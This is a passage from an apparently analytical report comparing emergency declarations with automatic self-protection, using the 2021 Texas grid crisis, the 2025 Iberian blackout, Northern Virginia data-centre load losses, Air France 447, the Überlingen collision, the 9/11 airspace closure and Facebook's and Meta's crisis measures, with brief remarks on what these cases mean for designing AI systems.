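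The three declarations took 65 minutes. The first order was far too small, but it got the utilities working half an hour before the worst moment. ERCOT gives each transmission company a share of the total cut, and the company disconnects circuits according to its own plan. The US Energy Department's *OE-417 Electric Emergency and Disturbance Report* (2021) lists 4,966 MW and 1.39 million customers cut off in Harris County, which includes Houston, starting at 1:20 a.m.

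The cuts peaked at 20,000 MW and the order lasted 70.5 hours, according to Coleman's NERC presentation *2021 Cold Weather*. An average of 34,000 MW of generation was unavailable between the morning of 15 February and the early afternoon of 17 February, according to *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), the report of the federal inquiry by NERC and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission. This was nearly half of ERCOT's highest recorded winter demand. More than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power, some for as long as four days. At least 210 people died during the storm, mostly from causes connected to the outages, such as hypothermia and carbon monoxide poisoning. ERCOT ended the emergency on the morning of 19 February, more than a day after it had lifted the last order to cut customers off.

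The emergency measures caused some of the harm. FERC and NERC found that the ordered power cuts also disconnected natural gas facilities that supplied fuel to power stations. The utilities' plans should have exempted those facilities, but a list of circuit numbers doesn't show what each circuit supplies. The cuts therefore reduced the electricity supply they were meant to protect, a serious design fault that people could have found before the emergency.

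The two layers also interfered with each other. Utilities normally rotate outages so that each neighbourhood loses power for a short time. But when an operator cuts off a circuit that has an under-frequency relay, that relay has no load left to cut if frequency falls later. FERC and NERC describe the difficulty of rotating such large outages while avoiding this overlap. Utilities with fewer circuits to use left the same people without power in the cold for longer.

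Declaring an emergency also depends on a working control room. The *OE-417 Electric Emergency and Disturbance Report* records that on the afternoon of 15 February, a control centre in Travis County, which includes Austin, lost the ability to monitor or control its part of the grid for two and a half hours. Under EU rules, losing control-room tools for that long would itself count as an emergency.

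### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

The Iberian blackout, the most severe in Europe in over 20 years, started with a voltage problem rather than a frequency problem. Voltage depends much more than frequency on local conditions, including reactive power, which moves back and forth in an alternating-current network without doing useful work. Lightly loaded lines produce reactive power, which raises voltage. Generators can absorb it, and so can shunt reactors, large coils that operators connect to the network to lower voltage.

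ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, convened a panel of 49 experts on the 28 April 2025 blackout, under two chairs from grids that the blackout had not affected (ENTSO-E, *28 April 2025 Blackout*, 2026). The panel published its final report in March 2026. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, the grid oscillated twice in the half hour before the collapse, with parts of it swinging against each other. Operators in Spain and France damped the oscillations by cutting exports and reconnecting lines, but this also left lines more lightly loaded and raised voltages.

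| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltages start to rise at many points in Spain |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, taking 355 MW of generation with it |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW of solar power disconnects near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | Another 928 MW of wind and solar power starts to disconnect in several provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe, and automatic load shedding starts |
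| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The last link, a direct-current line to France, disconnects |

The sequence took 84 seconds, with only 27 seconds between the first large disconnection and the last. The plants that disconnected had been absorbing reactive power, so each loss pushed voltage higher and caused the next one. Many solar and wind plants ran at a fixed ratio of reactive to useful power, as Spanish rules then required, so they absorbed less whenever their output fell, regardless of voltage. ENTSO-E's press briefing slides, *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), show that only about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected at 12:32. Operators had to connect the rest by hand and didn't have enough time.

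The official voltage limits would have given little reason to declare an emergency earlier. Spain allowed up to 435 kilovolts on its main network, while the limit in most of continental Europe is 420. Power stations had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kilovolts, depending on their age, and some disconnected earlier than the rules allowed. According to slides from Cambridge's Energy Policy Research Group, EPRG (2026), the voltage was still below 435 kilovolts when about 1.5 gigawatts of generation had already been lost, so an emergency state defined by that limit could hardly have warned anyone before the cascade started.

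Automatic load shedding was fast enough, but it was designed for a shortage of generation, not for excess voltage. It started as planned in both countries and met the applicable requirements, but frequency still collapsed. Cutting off customers removed demand that had been absorbing reactive power, which added to the excess voltage. Load shedding can also disconnect rooftop solar panels on the same circuits, so some of the cuts may have reduced supply. The panel's simulations suggest that larger reserves for absorbing reactive power could have prevented the cascade, but that more spinning mass in the generators, which slows changes in frequency, would not have kept Iberia in step with Europe.

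In July 2021, Iberia also separated from the rest of the European grid, after a fire in southern France disabled power lines. Frequency in Iberia dropped, the relays cut off customers, and the peninsula reconnected after about half an hour. ACER, the EU agency for energy regulators, published a final report which found that the defence plans "functioned properly". Load shedding worked in an emergency like the one it was designed for.

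The account of the 2025 collapse has gaps. WattClarity's *Final Report released 'Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal'* (2026) quotes the report's warning that many events happened too close together to put in exact order. Some plant owners had no fault recordings, so the panel couldn't determine why their plants had disconnected. These gaps probably don't change the main finding that the collapse was faster than any manual response.

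The Spanish government committee's *Non-confidential version of the report of the committee for the analysis* (2025) records that Spain declared an electricity crisis under a separate EU regulation once the blackout had begun, because the loss of supply had crossed that regulation's thresholds. Portugal's grid was running again by 12:22 a.m. the next day and Spain's by about 4 a.m., so the uncontrolled collapse ended much sooner than Texas's controlled outages. Most of Iberia's power stations were fit to restart, whereas many in Texas were frozen or short of gas, and control-room orders could not fix those problems.

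### When data centres all protect themselves

On the evening of 10 July 2024, a surge protector failed on a 230-kilovolt line in Northern Virginia, which has one of the world's largest concentrations of data centres. Power lines often reconnect automatically after a fault, because most faults, such as lightning strikes, clear by themselves. This fault was permanent, so the attempts to reconnect caused a series of very short voltage disturbances. Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts* reports that about 60 data centres then switched to backup power at once.

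NERC's *Incident Review* reported a loss of about 1,500 MW of demand. Grid operators plan for the sudden loss of a large power station, but they had never seen so much demand disconnect in response to a fault and had not anticipated it. Losing demand raises both frequency and voltage. This event caused no blackout, but the Iberian collapse began with rising voltage.

The data centres reacted alike because their protection worked in similar ways. NERC's *Large Load Disturbance & Industry Efforts* (2025) calls the approach "3 strikes you're out". The control system counts voltage disturbances and disconnects the site from the grid after the third in a short period. One disturbance might be harmless, but three in quick succession could mean that the supply is about to fail. The rule is reasonable for a single data centre, because switching to its batteries and generators unnecessarily does little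 harm, while switching too late could take its customers' services offline. The same backup means that cutting off grid power would not by itself stop an AI system running there.

The earlier example showed that a thousand banks using shared models might all miss the same crisis. The data centres in Virginia had the opposite problem, a shared false alarm. The line fault was minor, and their simultaneous response disturbed the grid more than the fault did. Each operator had chosen settings to protect its own equipment. Engineers coordinate the settings of under-frequency relays across sites, but nobody had done this for the data centres. Giving many AI systems the same self-detection rule, with the same sensitive threshold and fallback, could cause a similar problem.

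The warning did not lead to a fix in time to prevent a similar loss of about 1,500 MW in February 2025. *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) reports that another fault on a 230-kilovolt line, at 7:56 a.m. on 22 July 2026, caused about 3,800 MW of demand to move to backup power. This was the largest such event that PJM, the grid operator for Virginia and much of the eastern United States, had experienced, and two and a half times the size of the 2024 one. In an account published by PJM, Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs its operating committee, said of the data centres that "we feel they are disconnecting too early". Operators brought supply and demand back within the required limits in nine minutes, inside the 30 that NERC allows, and used other equipment to lower the voltage.

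NERC has asked whether large consumers should have to register with it and whether its standards should cover how they connect to the grid. Registration would treat a data centre's protection settings as part of the grid's defences. The data centres' owners fairly object that riding through more disturbances would put their equipment at more risk to protect somebody else's network, though their current settings shift risk onto that network.

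### Seconds, minutes and hours

The speed of an emergency limits who can deal with it. In the earlier formula, a declaration does less harm than self-detection when *d* < *m* × *T*. In the Iberian cascade, *T* was 84 seconds. Even if local protection had been certain to fail (*m* = 1), a declaration would have had to arrive and thousands of people act on it in that time. EU rules only require operators to check the state of their system every 15 minutes. The Texas shortage built up over more than an hour and lasted almost three days, which left time for judgement, though barely in the worst few minutes.

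Automatic protection covers only the emergencies that people anticipated. The panel on the Iberian blackout recommended extending it to fast voltage changes and switching shunt reactors automatically, so that relays would do in seconds what takes operators minutes. Both changes make sense, but they add more automatic devices that could react together in ways nobody has tested. The panel's recommendations to verify plants' protection settings and hold joint drills are therefore just as important.

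Declarations can still help in fast emergencies if they come before conditions start changing quickly. The EU's alert state exists for this purpose, and the panel recommended new indicators that would detect a weakened grid before voltages start to move quickly. In Iberia, the second oscillation ended at 12:22, ten minutes before voltages rose sharply. A warning then might have given operators time to connect more reactors. But the steps they had already taken against the oscillations helped raise the voltage, and they had disconnected some reactors minutes earlier because voltage was too low, so an early warning is useful only if operators know how the system is about to fail.

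Restarting a grid takes hours and requires someone with authority over the order of reconnection. In Spain, attempts to restart several regions on their own failed, so operators had to re-energise them from neighbouring regions. Phone systems at local network companies and power stations broke down while crews were trying to coordinate. Solar panels that reconnect too early can bring down a newly restored area, so the timing of their return can't be left to the automatic protection that disconnects them in a second.

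## Abnormal procedures in aviation

Grid operators can leave the first seconds of an emergency to automatic relays. Airliners often can't do the same with their computers, which hand control to the pilots when their data becomes unreliable. Aviation therefore prepares for abnormal conditions at three levels. The aircraft's computers detect some faults and switch to simpler control rules. The crew recognise a situation and follow a written procedure for it. The captain can declare an emergency and depart from the normal rules to deal with it. The loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009 and a mid-air collision over Überlingen, in southern Germany, in 2002 show how these arrangements can fail. On 11 September 2001, the US aviation authority also issued a declaration from the ground covering every civil aircraft in the country.

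### How an Airbus changes its own rules

On an Airbus A330, the pilot's sidestick sends electrical signals to computers, which calculate how far to move the control surfaces on the wings and tail. Engineers call the rules for this calculation *control laws*. The *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by BEA, the French accident investigation agency, describes three main ones.

| Control law | What the sidestick does | What protects the aircraft |
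|---|---|---|
| Normal | Sets how sharply the aircraft pitches and how fast it rolls | Computers limit pitch, bank, speed and the angle at which the wings meet the air, so the pilot can't stall the aircraft |
| Alternate | Pitch works as before; in one version, the stick moves the roll surfaces directly | Fewer limits, and a stall warning instead of stall protection |
| Direct | Moves all the control surfaces directly | No limits, only the stall warning |

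A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle and loses much of its lift. At high altitude the margin before a stall is small. In cruise, an A330 flies only about 1.5 degrees below the angle that sets off the stall warning.

The computers depend heavily on airspeed, which they get from three separate systems. Each uses a Pitot probe, a tube that faces the oncoming air. The computers normally use the middle of the three speeds. If one speed strays too far from the other two, they discard it and average the other two. If those two then disagree, the computers reject both and switch to alternate law.

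This comparison works only if the probes fail independently. Two probes that ice up in the same way can agree with each other and outvote the correct one, much as the thousand banks shared a blind spot. As a partial safeguard, the computers also switch to alternate law when the speed they are using falls by more than 30 knots in one second. An airliner would have to brake at about 1.5 g to slow down that quickly, so the reading must be wrong.

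All of this is self-detection, and it takes about a second. But the fallback is harder for people than normal operation. When the speeds disagree, the autopilot usually disconnects as well, so the pilots have to hand-fly an aircraft that has lost some of its protection and instruments. The sepsis committee and the bank supervisors also fell back on human judgement, but they had days to use it.

The systems also return to normal under different rules. The control law usually stays in alternate for the rest of the flight, and the autopilot stays off until a pilot switches it back on. The *flight director*, a pair of crossbars on the pilot's display that shows which way to steer, returns by itself once two speed readings have agreed for about a second.

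### Checklists and the captain's authority

For most failures, the A330's central display shows a message and the steps to take. For the rest, the pilots have to recognise the problem and find the right procedure in a handbook. If there is no time to look it up, they start with *memory items*, a few steps they have learned by heart.

Unreliable airspeed is one of these cases. The pilots switch off the autopilot, flight directors and automatic thrust, then set a known nose angle (5 degrees in cruise) and thrust. At that angle and thrust, the aircraft will fly at a safe speed whatever its instruments show. Once it is stable, the crew look up more precise values in a table and work out which speed source is faulty. The procedure suits an emergency because the pilots can make the aircraft safe before they understand what went wrong.

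Pilots still have to decide that a procedure applies. Air France had split Airbus's procedure in two. Its pilots were to carry out the memory items if they doubted a speed reading and the flight was "dangerously affected", and otherwise consult the handbook. BEA found that pilots generally associated the condition for the memory items with avoiding high ground, so it was a poor fit for a fault at 35,000 feet over the ocean.

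The captain's authority covers situations that no checklist describes. Section 91.3 of the US aviation rules (eCFR, *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*) makes the captain the final authority on the operation of the aircraft. In an in-flight emergency that requires immediate action, it also allows the captain to depart from any of the general flight rules "to the extent required to meet that emergency". The US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA's) *Emergency Procedures* (2015) adds that a captain who departs from a controller's clearance must tell the controllers as soon as possible and get a new one.

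Under the US rule, the permission comes from the emergency itself, so a captain can act first and use the radio afterwards. Once the captain declares the emergency, controllers move other traffic out of the way, and an aircraft in distress has priority over all others. The captain may have to justify the decision later in a written report. A captain already has this power when an emergency starts, whereas EU bank supervisors had to wait for a new law in 2020.

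### Air France 447

Flight 447 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on the evening of 31 May 2009 with 228 people on board. Shortly after 2 a.m. UTC, the captain left the cockpit to rest, and two co-pilots took over. The aircraft was flying through high cloud near the equator, where ice crystals blocked its Pitot probes.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | The autopilot disconnects and the control law changes from normal to alternate. One co-pilot takes over and pulls the nose up |
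| 2:10:16 | The other co-pilot says "we've lost the speeds" |
| 2:10:36 | The speed on the left display is correct again, after 29 seconds |
| 2:10:51 | The stall warning starts and sounds for 54 seconds. The pilot keeps pulling the nose up |
| Shortly after 2:11 | All three displayed speeds agree. The aircraft reaches about 38,000 feet, 3,000 above its cruising level |
| 2:11:42 | The captain returns. The aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet a minute |
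| 2:14:28 | The aircraft hits the sea, killing everyone on board |

The Flight Safety Foundation writes that the flight-control system was "reacting as designed" when it rejected the speed data and changed to a lower control law. The fault was brief, as this kind of icing usually is. BEA simulated the first 50 seconds without the pilot's inputs and found that the aircraft would have rolled gradually to the left, with little change in pitch or altitude. The pilots had time to carry out the procedure but never started it.

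BEA's study of 13 earlier cases of unreliable airspeed on the A330 and its sister model, the A340, suggests that the failure went beyond these two startled co-pilots. It found no sign that any of the crews had carried out the procedure, and four crews did not even identify the problem. All 13 flights stayed within safe limits, so the airline, the manufacturer and the authorities considered that the procedure had dealt with the risk, and they mainly worked on the probes. No flight had gone badly enough to reveal that crews weren't using the procedure.

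BEA gives several reasons why a crew might not make the connection. The most important is that no message on the display identified the problem. The monitor that changed the control law had been designed for events such as the icing of several Pitot probes, and it worked, but the crew saw only a list of consequences, such as the loss of automatic thrust and the change to alternate law. One message gave a maximum speed and none gave a minimum, which may have suggested that the danger was flying too fast.

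The second reason was training. Both co-pilots had practised the procedure in a simulator within the previous six months, but the exercise took place at low altitude and included no messages on the central display. In the real event, the messages arrived in quick succession, and one pilot spent several seconds reading them aloud while the other climbed. The pilots had practised the steps but not how to recognise when to use them. BEA warns that speed faults can appear in too many ways for any training programme to cover, so a clear message on the display would probably have helped more than extra simulator sessions.

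The flight director made things worse. When two airspeed readings agreed again, its crossbars came back on their own, in a mode set to climb at 6,000 feet a minute, and later at 1,400. BEA questions whether they should have reappeared automatically. The pilot may have trusted them because their return suggested that the computers had found them valid. In two of the 13 earlier cases, crews switched the autopilot back on while two airspeed readings agreed but were both wrong. An automatic exit rule that relies on the same sensors as the alarm can end the abnormal mode too early.

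The stall warning had also sounded in nine of the 13 earlier cases, usually for a moment in turbulence, and almost all the crews who heard it considered it surprising and irrelevant. Its designers had set it to turn off when all three measured speeds were below 60 knots, because the sensors that measure the wing's angle are unreliable in such slow air. On flight 447, the speeds fell below that limit in the deep stall and the warning stopped. When the pilot correctly pushed the nose down, the readings became valid and the warning started again. At least twice, he responded by pulling the nose up, and the warning stopped. A detector that turns off outside the range its designers expected can be mistaken for one that has found nothing wrong.

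Nobody on the ground could have helped the crew, who sent no distress message and were outside radar coverage. Controllers expected to hear from the aircraft at about 2:20, but radio contact often failed in that area, so they treated the silence as normal. The first official alert went out at 8:22. The aircraft had already crashed by 2:20, so a faster alert could only have helped the search.

The computers could have been designed to carry out the first memory items themselves, because these steps need only a nose angle and a thrust setting, neither of which depends on the Pitot probes. Automating them would have removed the surprise from the first minute. It would also have given pilots another automatic mode to understand, and it would have done harm if it started at the wrong moment, such as close to mountains. BEA's 41 recommendations covered pilot training, simulators and cockpit design,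 among other subjects.

### Two instructions at once

At Überlingen, the crew received a clear alarm that conflicted with a clear order from the ground. Since the 1990s, airliners have carried a collision-avoidance system called TCAS, which queries equipment on nearby aircraft to work out their distance and altitude. If another aircraft comes too close, a recorded voice calls out "traffic, traffic". If the danger grows, the voice tells the crew to climb or descend. When both aircraft carry TCAS, the two systems coordinate so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend.

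On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were both flying at 36,000 feet on paths that crossed near Lake Constance, in airspace that a controller in Zurich was handling. The Tupolev carried 69 people, most of them passengers on a charter flight to Barcelona, and the Boeing carried two pilots. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's BFU, reconstructs the last 50 seconds before the collision.

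| Time (UTC) | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | On-board voice: "traffic, traffic" | On-board voice: "traffic, traffic" |
| 21:34:49 | Controller tells the crew to descend to 35,000 feet | |
| 21:34:56 | On-board voice: "climb, climb". The pilot starts to descend | On-board voice: "descend, descend". The pilot starts to descend within two seconds |
| 21:35:03 | Controller repeats the order to descend | |
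| 21:35:10 | | On-board voice: "increase descent" |
| 21:35:19 | | Crew tell the controller that they are descending because of TCAS |
| 21:35:24 | On-board voice: "increase climb" | |
| 21:35:32 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people died. The aircraft collided because one crew followed the alarm and the other followed the controller. Either instruction alone would have kept them apart. If neither aircraft had carried the alarm and the Boeing had stayed level, the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below it. If both crews had followed the alarm, one would have climbed while the other descended.

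The Tupolev's crew noticed the conflict between the alarm and the controller's order. Three seconds after the alarm, the co-pilot pointed out that it was an instruction to climb, and the captain replied, "He is guiding us down." The pilot at the controls pulled back briefly, which stopped the descent from getting steeper. Then the controller repeated his order, and the pilot pushed forward again. The crew spent much of their remaining time on whether to follow the alarm or the controller, a question that somebody should have settled years earlier.

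The controller did not know about the alarm. The Tupolev's crew didn't report it, and the Boeing's crew reported it only 13 seconds before the collision. He also told the Tupolev's crew that the other aircraft was on their right when it was on their left. He was alone on duty because a colleague had gone to rest, a practice that the Swiss air navigation company had tolerated for years. According to AINonline's *German collision was the first of the TCAS era* (2008), the ground system that warns controllers of conflicts was out of service, and so was the main telephone line. He gave his instruction 43 seconds before the crash, but the article reports that he should have given it at least 90 seconds before, when it might have resolved the conflict without any alarm going off.

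Written rules did not settle which instruction the crew should follow. BFU found that the international and national regulations, and the instructions from the manufacturer and the airlines, were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's manual prohibited manoeuvres against the alarm but also told crews to make contact with the other aircraft before following the alarm. Russia's published right-of-way rules required a captain who saw another aircraft on the left, at the same level and on a collision course, to descend, as the controller had ordered. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* notes that regulators and equipment makers had interpreted the international rules in different ways.

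The Boeing's pilots had also practised responding to the alarm in a simulator, the captain as recently as the week before. The Tupolev's crew had completed 40 hours of theory and eight hours of practice on the ground, but had no simulator training. Without that training, it is harder for a crew to apply the rule in 36 seconds while a controller repeats an order that conflicts with it.

The danger was already known. Albright's *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937* describes a near-collision over Japan in January 2001, when a trainee controller's instructions conflicted with the alarms on two airliners carrying 677 people. The aircraft missed each other by 35 feet. Albright adds that US rules already gave the alarm priority over the controller, while international rules did not specify which to follow.

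BFU concluded that the only sensible procedure was for the crew to obey the alarm at once and then tell the controller. A passage from its analysis, reproduced on a pilots' forum as *Investigation Report May 2004*, explains that checking with the controller first could use up the time needed to avoid the collision. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency that sets international flight rules, adopted this precedence. Pilots must follow the alarm even if it contradicts a controller, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft, and they must not manoeuvre against it. Once a crew reports that it is following the alarm, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the conflict is over.

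The reasons for this order are speed and coordination. In the last half minute, the two on-board systems exchange data directly and choose opposite directions, while a controller speaks to one aircraft at a time. Before then, the controller has the better view of the traffic and remains in charge. The alarm can't detect an aircraft without a working transponder, the device that answers its signals. The Tupolev's manual also ranked the alarm below the system that warns of approaching ground. Designers of AI systems that have their own alarms and also receive outside declarations will also have to rank them.

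Even with a clear rule, crews can still follow the controller instead of the collision alarm. In June 2011, two airliners near Bern came within 50 feet vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally of each other. One crew followed the alarm at first but then went back to the controller's instructions, according to a summary of the Swiss investigation that Squawk7777 (2013) copied to a pilots' forum. Pilots obey controllers on every ordinary flight, so they have to practise following the alarm instead.

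### The order to land, 11 September 2001

No on-board system could have detected the emergency of 11 September 2001, because the aircraft were working normally and hijackers were flying them. The captains could not declare an emergency once they had lost control of the cockpit. Someone on the ground had to recognise that several separate events were part of one attack.

The first aircraft hit the World Trade Center in New York at 8:46 a.m. and the second at 9:03. Controllers in New York first restricted traffic in their own area. AINonline (2007) reports that the FAA's administrator, Jane Garvey, ordered a national stop on take-offs at 9:26, after a verbal order from the transport secretary, Norman Mineta. She signed the written version three minutes later. The stop kept more aircraft from taking off but did not affect those already in the air.

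The order to land came from lower down, from Ben Sliney, the national operations manager at the FAA's command centre near Washington. At 9:42, the centre learned from television news that an aircraft had hit the Pentagon. Soon afterwards, Sliney told all FAA facilities to instruct every aircraft to land at the nearest airport. Garvey later told Congress that the order went out at 9:45 and that it was the first of its kind. The FAA already controlled the use of US airspace, so it needed no new law. The declaration was purely discretionary, since no threshold defined how many hijackings justified closing the airspace.

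The September 11 order to land applied to everyone, so it didn't depend on how many aircraft were flying. Counts vary, and AINonline lists an early estimate of 4,300, a later FAA figure of 4,546 and Garvey's figure of 4,873, which included only flights under instrument rules. AINonline's *Shutdown of National Airspace System Was ‘Organized Mayhem’* (2001) reports that 17,500 controllers brought the aircraft down and that the country had 460 airports with control towers, about one for every ten aircraft. Controllers diverted 120 flights arriving from overseas to Canada and sent the others back. According to the FAA, as quoted in Indiana Daily Student's *FAA closes all U.S. airports* (2001), all domestic commercial flights except the four hijacked ones had landed by early afternoon.

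The order worked even though nobody had rehearsed it on that scale. Most of the aircraft were already in radio contact with a controller, so one instruction from the command centre could reach them within minutes, much as a halt at the exchange reaches every trading program. The task was also familiar, since pilots land and controllers guide them down every day. The co-pilots of flight 447, by contrast, had to fly by hand at high altitude, which they had hardly practised. When an order applies to every aircraft, any pilot who disobeys it is also easier to spot.

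But the order came 42 minutes after the second impact, by which time three of the four hijacked aircraft had hit their targets. The fourth crashed in Pennsylvania at 10:03 after its passengers fought back. The order could have prevented only further attacks, and the delay suggests that even people with the authority to give it and a direct line to every cockpit need time to be sure.

Ending the closure was harder than starting it, because pilots could land using their existing checklists, but nobody had a ready-made list of conditions for letting them take off again. On the first day, the FAA set noon the next day, Wednesday, as the earliest time it might lift the ban. Commercial flights resumed from Thursday, 13 September, under new conditions that officials had drawn up while the airports were closed. Passengers could no longer check in luggage at the kerb, and airports added security officers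 and random checks. Reagan National, the airport closest to the Pentagon, did not reopen until 4 October.

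## Crisis settings on online platforms

Facebook prepared emergency settings for the software that ranks posts and recommends groups, and switched them on for the US election of November 2020. It had no good rule for switching them off, and it withdrew many of them weeks before a crowd stormed the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Its parent company, now called Meta, has since adopted a formal crisis procedure, and an EU law lets the European Commission demand crisis measures from the largest platforms. An older agreement in New York limits what Uber's pricing software can charge during an emergency.

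### Facebook's "break the glass" measures

Facebook's ranking software predicts which posts each user will react to and puts those near the top of the feed. Other software suggests groups to join. In a disputed election, false claims and calls for violence can attract many reactions, which the software treats as ordinary interest. Facebook therefore prepared what its staff called "break the glass" measures, which were changes to these systems for extraordinary circumstances.

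Outsiders know about the measures mainly from documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, gave to the SEC and Congress, and from material that Meta gave to the congressional committee investigating the attack. The table combines accounts of these documents from Tech Policy Press' *We Know a Little About Meta's Break Glass Measures*, Good Morning America's *Facebook whistleblower documents offer new revelations about Jan. 6 response*, The Markup's *Leaked Facebook Documents Reveal How Company Failed on Election Promise* (2021) and a report in Fortune (2021).

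| Measure | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Show fewer people videos from publishers with a low quality score | Apparently never withdrawn |
| Show fewer people posts by users who repeatedly shared claims that fact-checkers had rated false | Withdrawn in December 2020, restored for a short time in January 2021 |
| Freeze comments on some group posts | Active in 2020, withdrawn before 6 January |
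| Stop groups from adding terms to their names that attacked the election result | Active in 2020, withdrawn before 6 January |
| Stop recommending political groups | Promised before the election, but some recommendations continued into January |
| Stop certain videos from spreading rapidly | Approved on 6 January |

Like the sepsis committee in Michigan, Facebook's managers judged the situation themselves and changed the settings of their own systems, but Facebook's systems served far more people. According to an internal spreadsheet described by the Associated Press in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021), the managers withdrew as many as 22 of the measures at some point after the election.

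Haugen said that Facebook turned the measures off as soon as the election was over. Facebook disputed this in *Our Comprehensive Approach to Protecting the US 2020 Elections Through Inauguration Day* (2021), writing that it kept many of them for more than a month after news organisations called the election for Joe Biden on 7 November, and until after signs of potential threats had levelled off. The withdrawals that Tech Policy Press dates to December fit Facebook's account better.

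Even on that account, Facebook's rule for ending the emergency measures was weak. The company looked for signs of danger while the measures were running. If they worked, they would have reduced the posts and user reports it was monitoring, so low numbers could not show that it was safe to withdraw them. Facebook also knew that Congress was due to count the electoral votes on 6 January and that the new president would take office on 20 January. An expiry date at the end of January would have covered both events without anybody having to predict an attack.

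Rioters began to enter the Capitol just after 2 p.m. At emergency meetings later that day, Facebook's managers approved the limits on viral videos and lowered the ranking of some posts. Andy Stone, a Facebook spokesperson, said the measures the company needed at the time stayed in place well into February, according to a New York Times report carried by the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette.

### What the measures achieved

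The internal documents contain more evidence about Facebook's failures than about the effect of any one setting. According to Good Morning America, users on 6 January reported posts for inciting violence at about seven times the previous week's hourly rate. That increase is a measure of the emergency, but it doesn't show how many of those posts the withdrawn settings would have stopped. Facebook called it absurd to blame the attack on how it had used one of its many protections, and wrote that the people who broke the law and those who incited them were responsible. That is a fair answer to the charge that Facebook caused the attack, but it does not justify when Facebook withdrew the settings.

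At least one measure did not work as promised. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, had told Congress under oath that Facebook had stopped recommending political groups. On 19 January 2021, The Markup revealed that it was still doing so, and that users in some of the groups were advocating violence. Facebook started to investigate the "leakage" the same day, and the matter went up to Zuckerberg. The Markup attributes the failure to technical miscommunications and high-level decisions. It was also difficult for the software to identify political groups, because a group about something else could quickly turn to politics. An emergency setting that depends on a classifier can therefore fail because of the classifier's errors.

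An internal Facebook report on the "Stop the Steal" groups, which claimed that the election had been stolen, concluded that an "early focus on individual violations made us miss the harm in the broader network". Moderators and software had checked posts one at a time, and many of the posts broke no rule. The detectors that can't recognise a single €300 withdrawal as part of a bank run have a similar problem. NPR (2021) adds that Facebook took comfort from having avoided the scenarios it had prepared for, while the movement was growing on its platform.

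The settings probably reduced misinformation to some extent, and there is some evidence of this from outside the company. Between September and December 2020, researchers working with Meta ran a large experiment comparing the ordinary feed with one in date order. Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues re-examined the period and reported in 2024 that the emergency settings had reduced misinformation in the ordinary feed during the experiment. The experiment's results therefore did not describe the feed that people use in normal times. To interpret data from that period, companies and regulators need a record of when each emergency setting was active.

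### Meta's Crisis Policy Protocol

Meta suspended Donald Trump's accounts after the Capitol attack. In 2021, the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, examined the suspension and recommended a policy for crises. Meta must follow the Board's decisions on individual posts but can reject its recommendations. It accepted this one in part and announced its Crisis Policy Protocol in August 2022. Meta consulted more than 50 outside experts on the protocol. Meta's *Crisis Policy Protocol* (2023) briefly describes it as a framework for assessing the risk of imminent harm and choosing "specific policy and product actions".

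Meta has published little about how it designates a crisis. In a reply to an earlier decision on violence in Ethiopia, it explained that it would not publish the protocol with its content rules because the protocol guides staff in using existing powers and doesn't tell users what they may post. Each designation is discretionary because, according to the Oversight Board, Meta has a list of conditions that may or may not lead to activation.

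Meta's operations staff also have a separate procedure, the Crisis Assessment Framework, which they updated in the summer of 2024. Before designating a crisis, they check how much user reports have risen, whether the usual detection tools can follow the trend, and whether ordinary enforcement is keeping up. Meta says these assessments nearly always match a designation under the protocol.

A designation gives Meta's staff a set of extra powers and resources. Some of the tools they use alongside it are:

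- a *Temporary High-Risk Location*, where Meta removes content that it would otherwise allow, such as any call to bring weapons there;
- an operations centre that brings together specialists from across the company, which Meta's *How we assess global risks* presents as a separate measure;
- a "Trending Event" label, which directs fact-checkers to viral claims about the crisis.

### The UK riots of 2024

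On 29 July 2024, a 17-year-old killed three girls at a dance workshop in Southport, in north-west England. False claims that the attacker was a Muslim asylum seeker spread online, and riots followed in many towns. The Oversight Board's *Posts Supporting UK Riots* (2025) uses three Facebook posts to reconstruct what Meta did.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 29 July | The attack in Southport |
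| 30 July | Police deny the rumours at noon. The riots begin, and a crowd throws bricks and petrol bombs at a mosque |
| 31 July | One user calls for people to smash mosques. Another shares an image of Muslim men with a knife chasing a toddler |
| 4 August | A third user shares an image of a giant man chasing Muslims, with a time and place for a gathering |
| 6 August | Meta designates the whole UK a Temporary High-Risk Location |
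| 7 August | The riots end |
| 20 August | The designation ends |

The designation lasted 15 days, only two of which fell during the nine days of riots. Meta also activated the protocol in August, but did not set up an operations centre. The Oversight Board concluded that these steps came too late, because they would have been most useful in the first hours and days, when users were spreading the rumours and organising the violence.

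Users reported all three posts, but Meta's automated tools judged each one acceptable and then rejected the users' appeals. No one at Meta looked at the posts until the Oversight Board chose the cases months later. Meta then removed the first post but defended the two images. It argued that the image of the giant man did not threaten anyone in particular, and that the four men in the image with the toddler referred to the falsely accused attacker. The Oversight Board overruled Meta on both images.

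Counting from the first riot, the designation took seven days (*d*) and the crisis lasted nine (*T*). By a rough estimate from the earlier formula, a declaration that slow does less harm than self-detection only if the automated tools miss more than about 78% of the crisis (7/9). The tools missed all three cases here, but the Oversight Board picked those cases because they were troubling, so they are weak evidence of the overall miss rate. The formula also assumes that harm occurs at a steady rate, which was not true of the riots.

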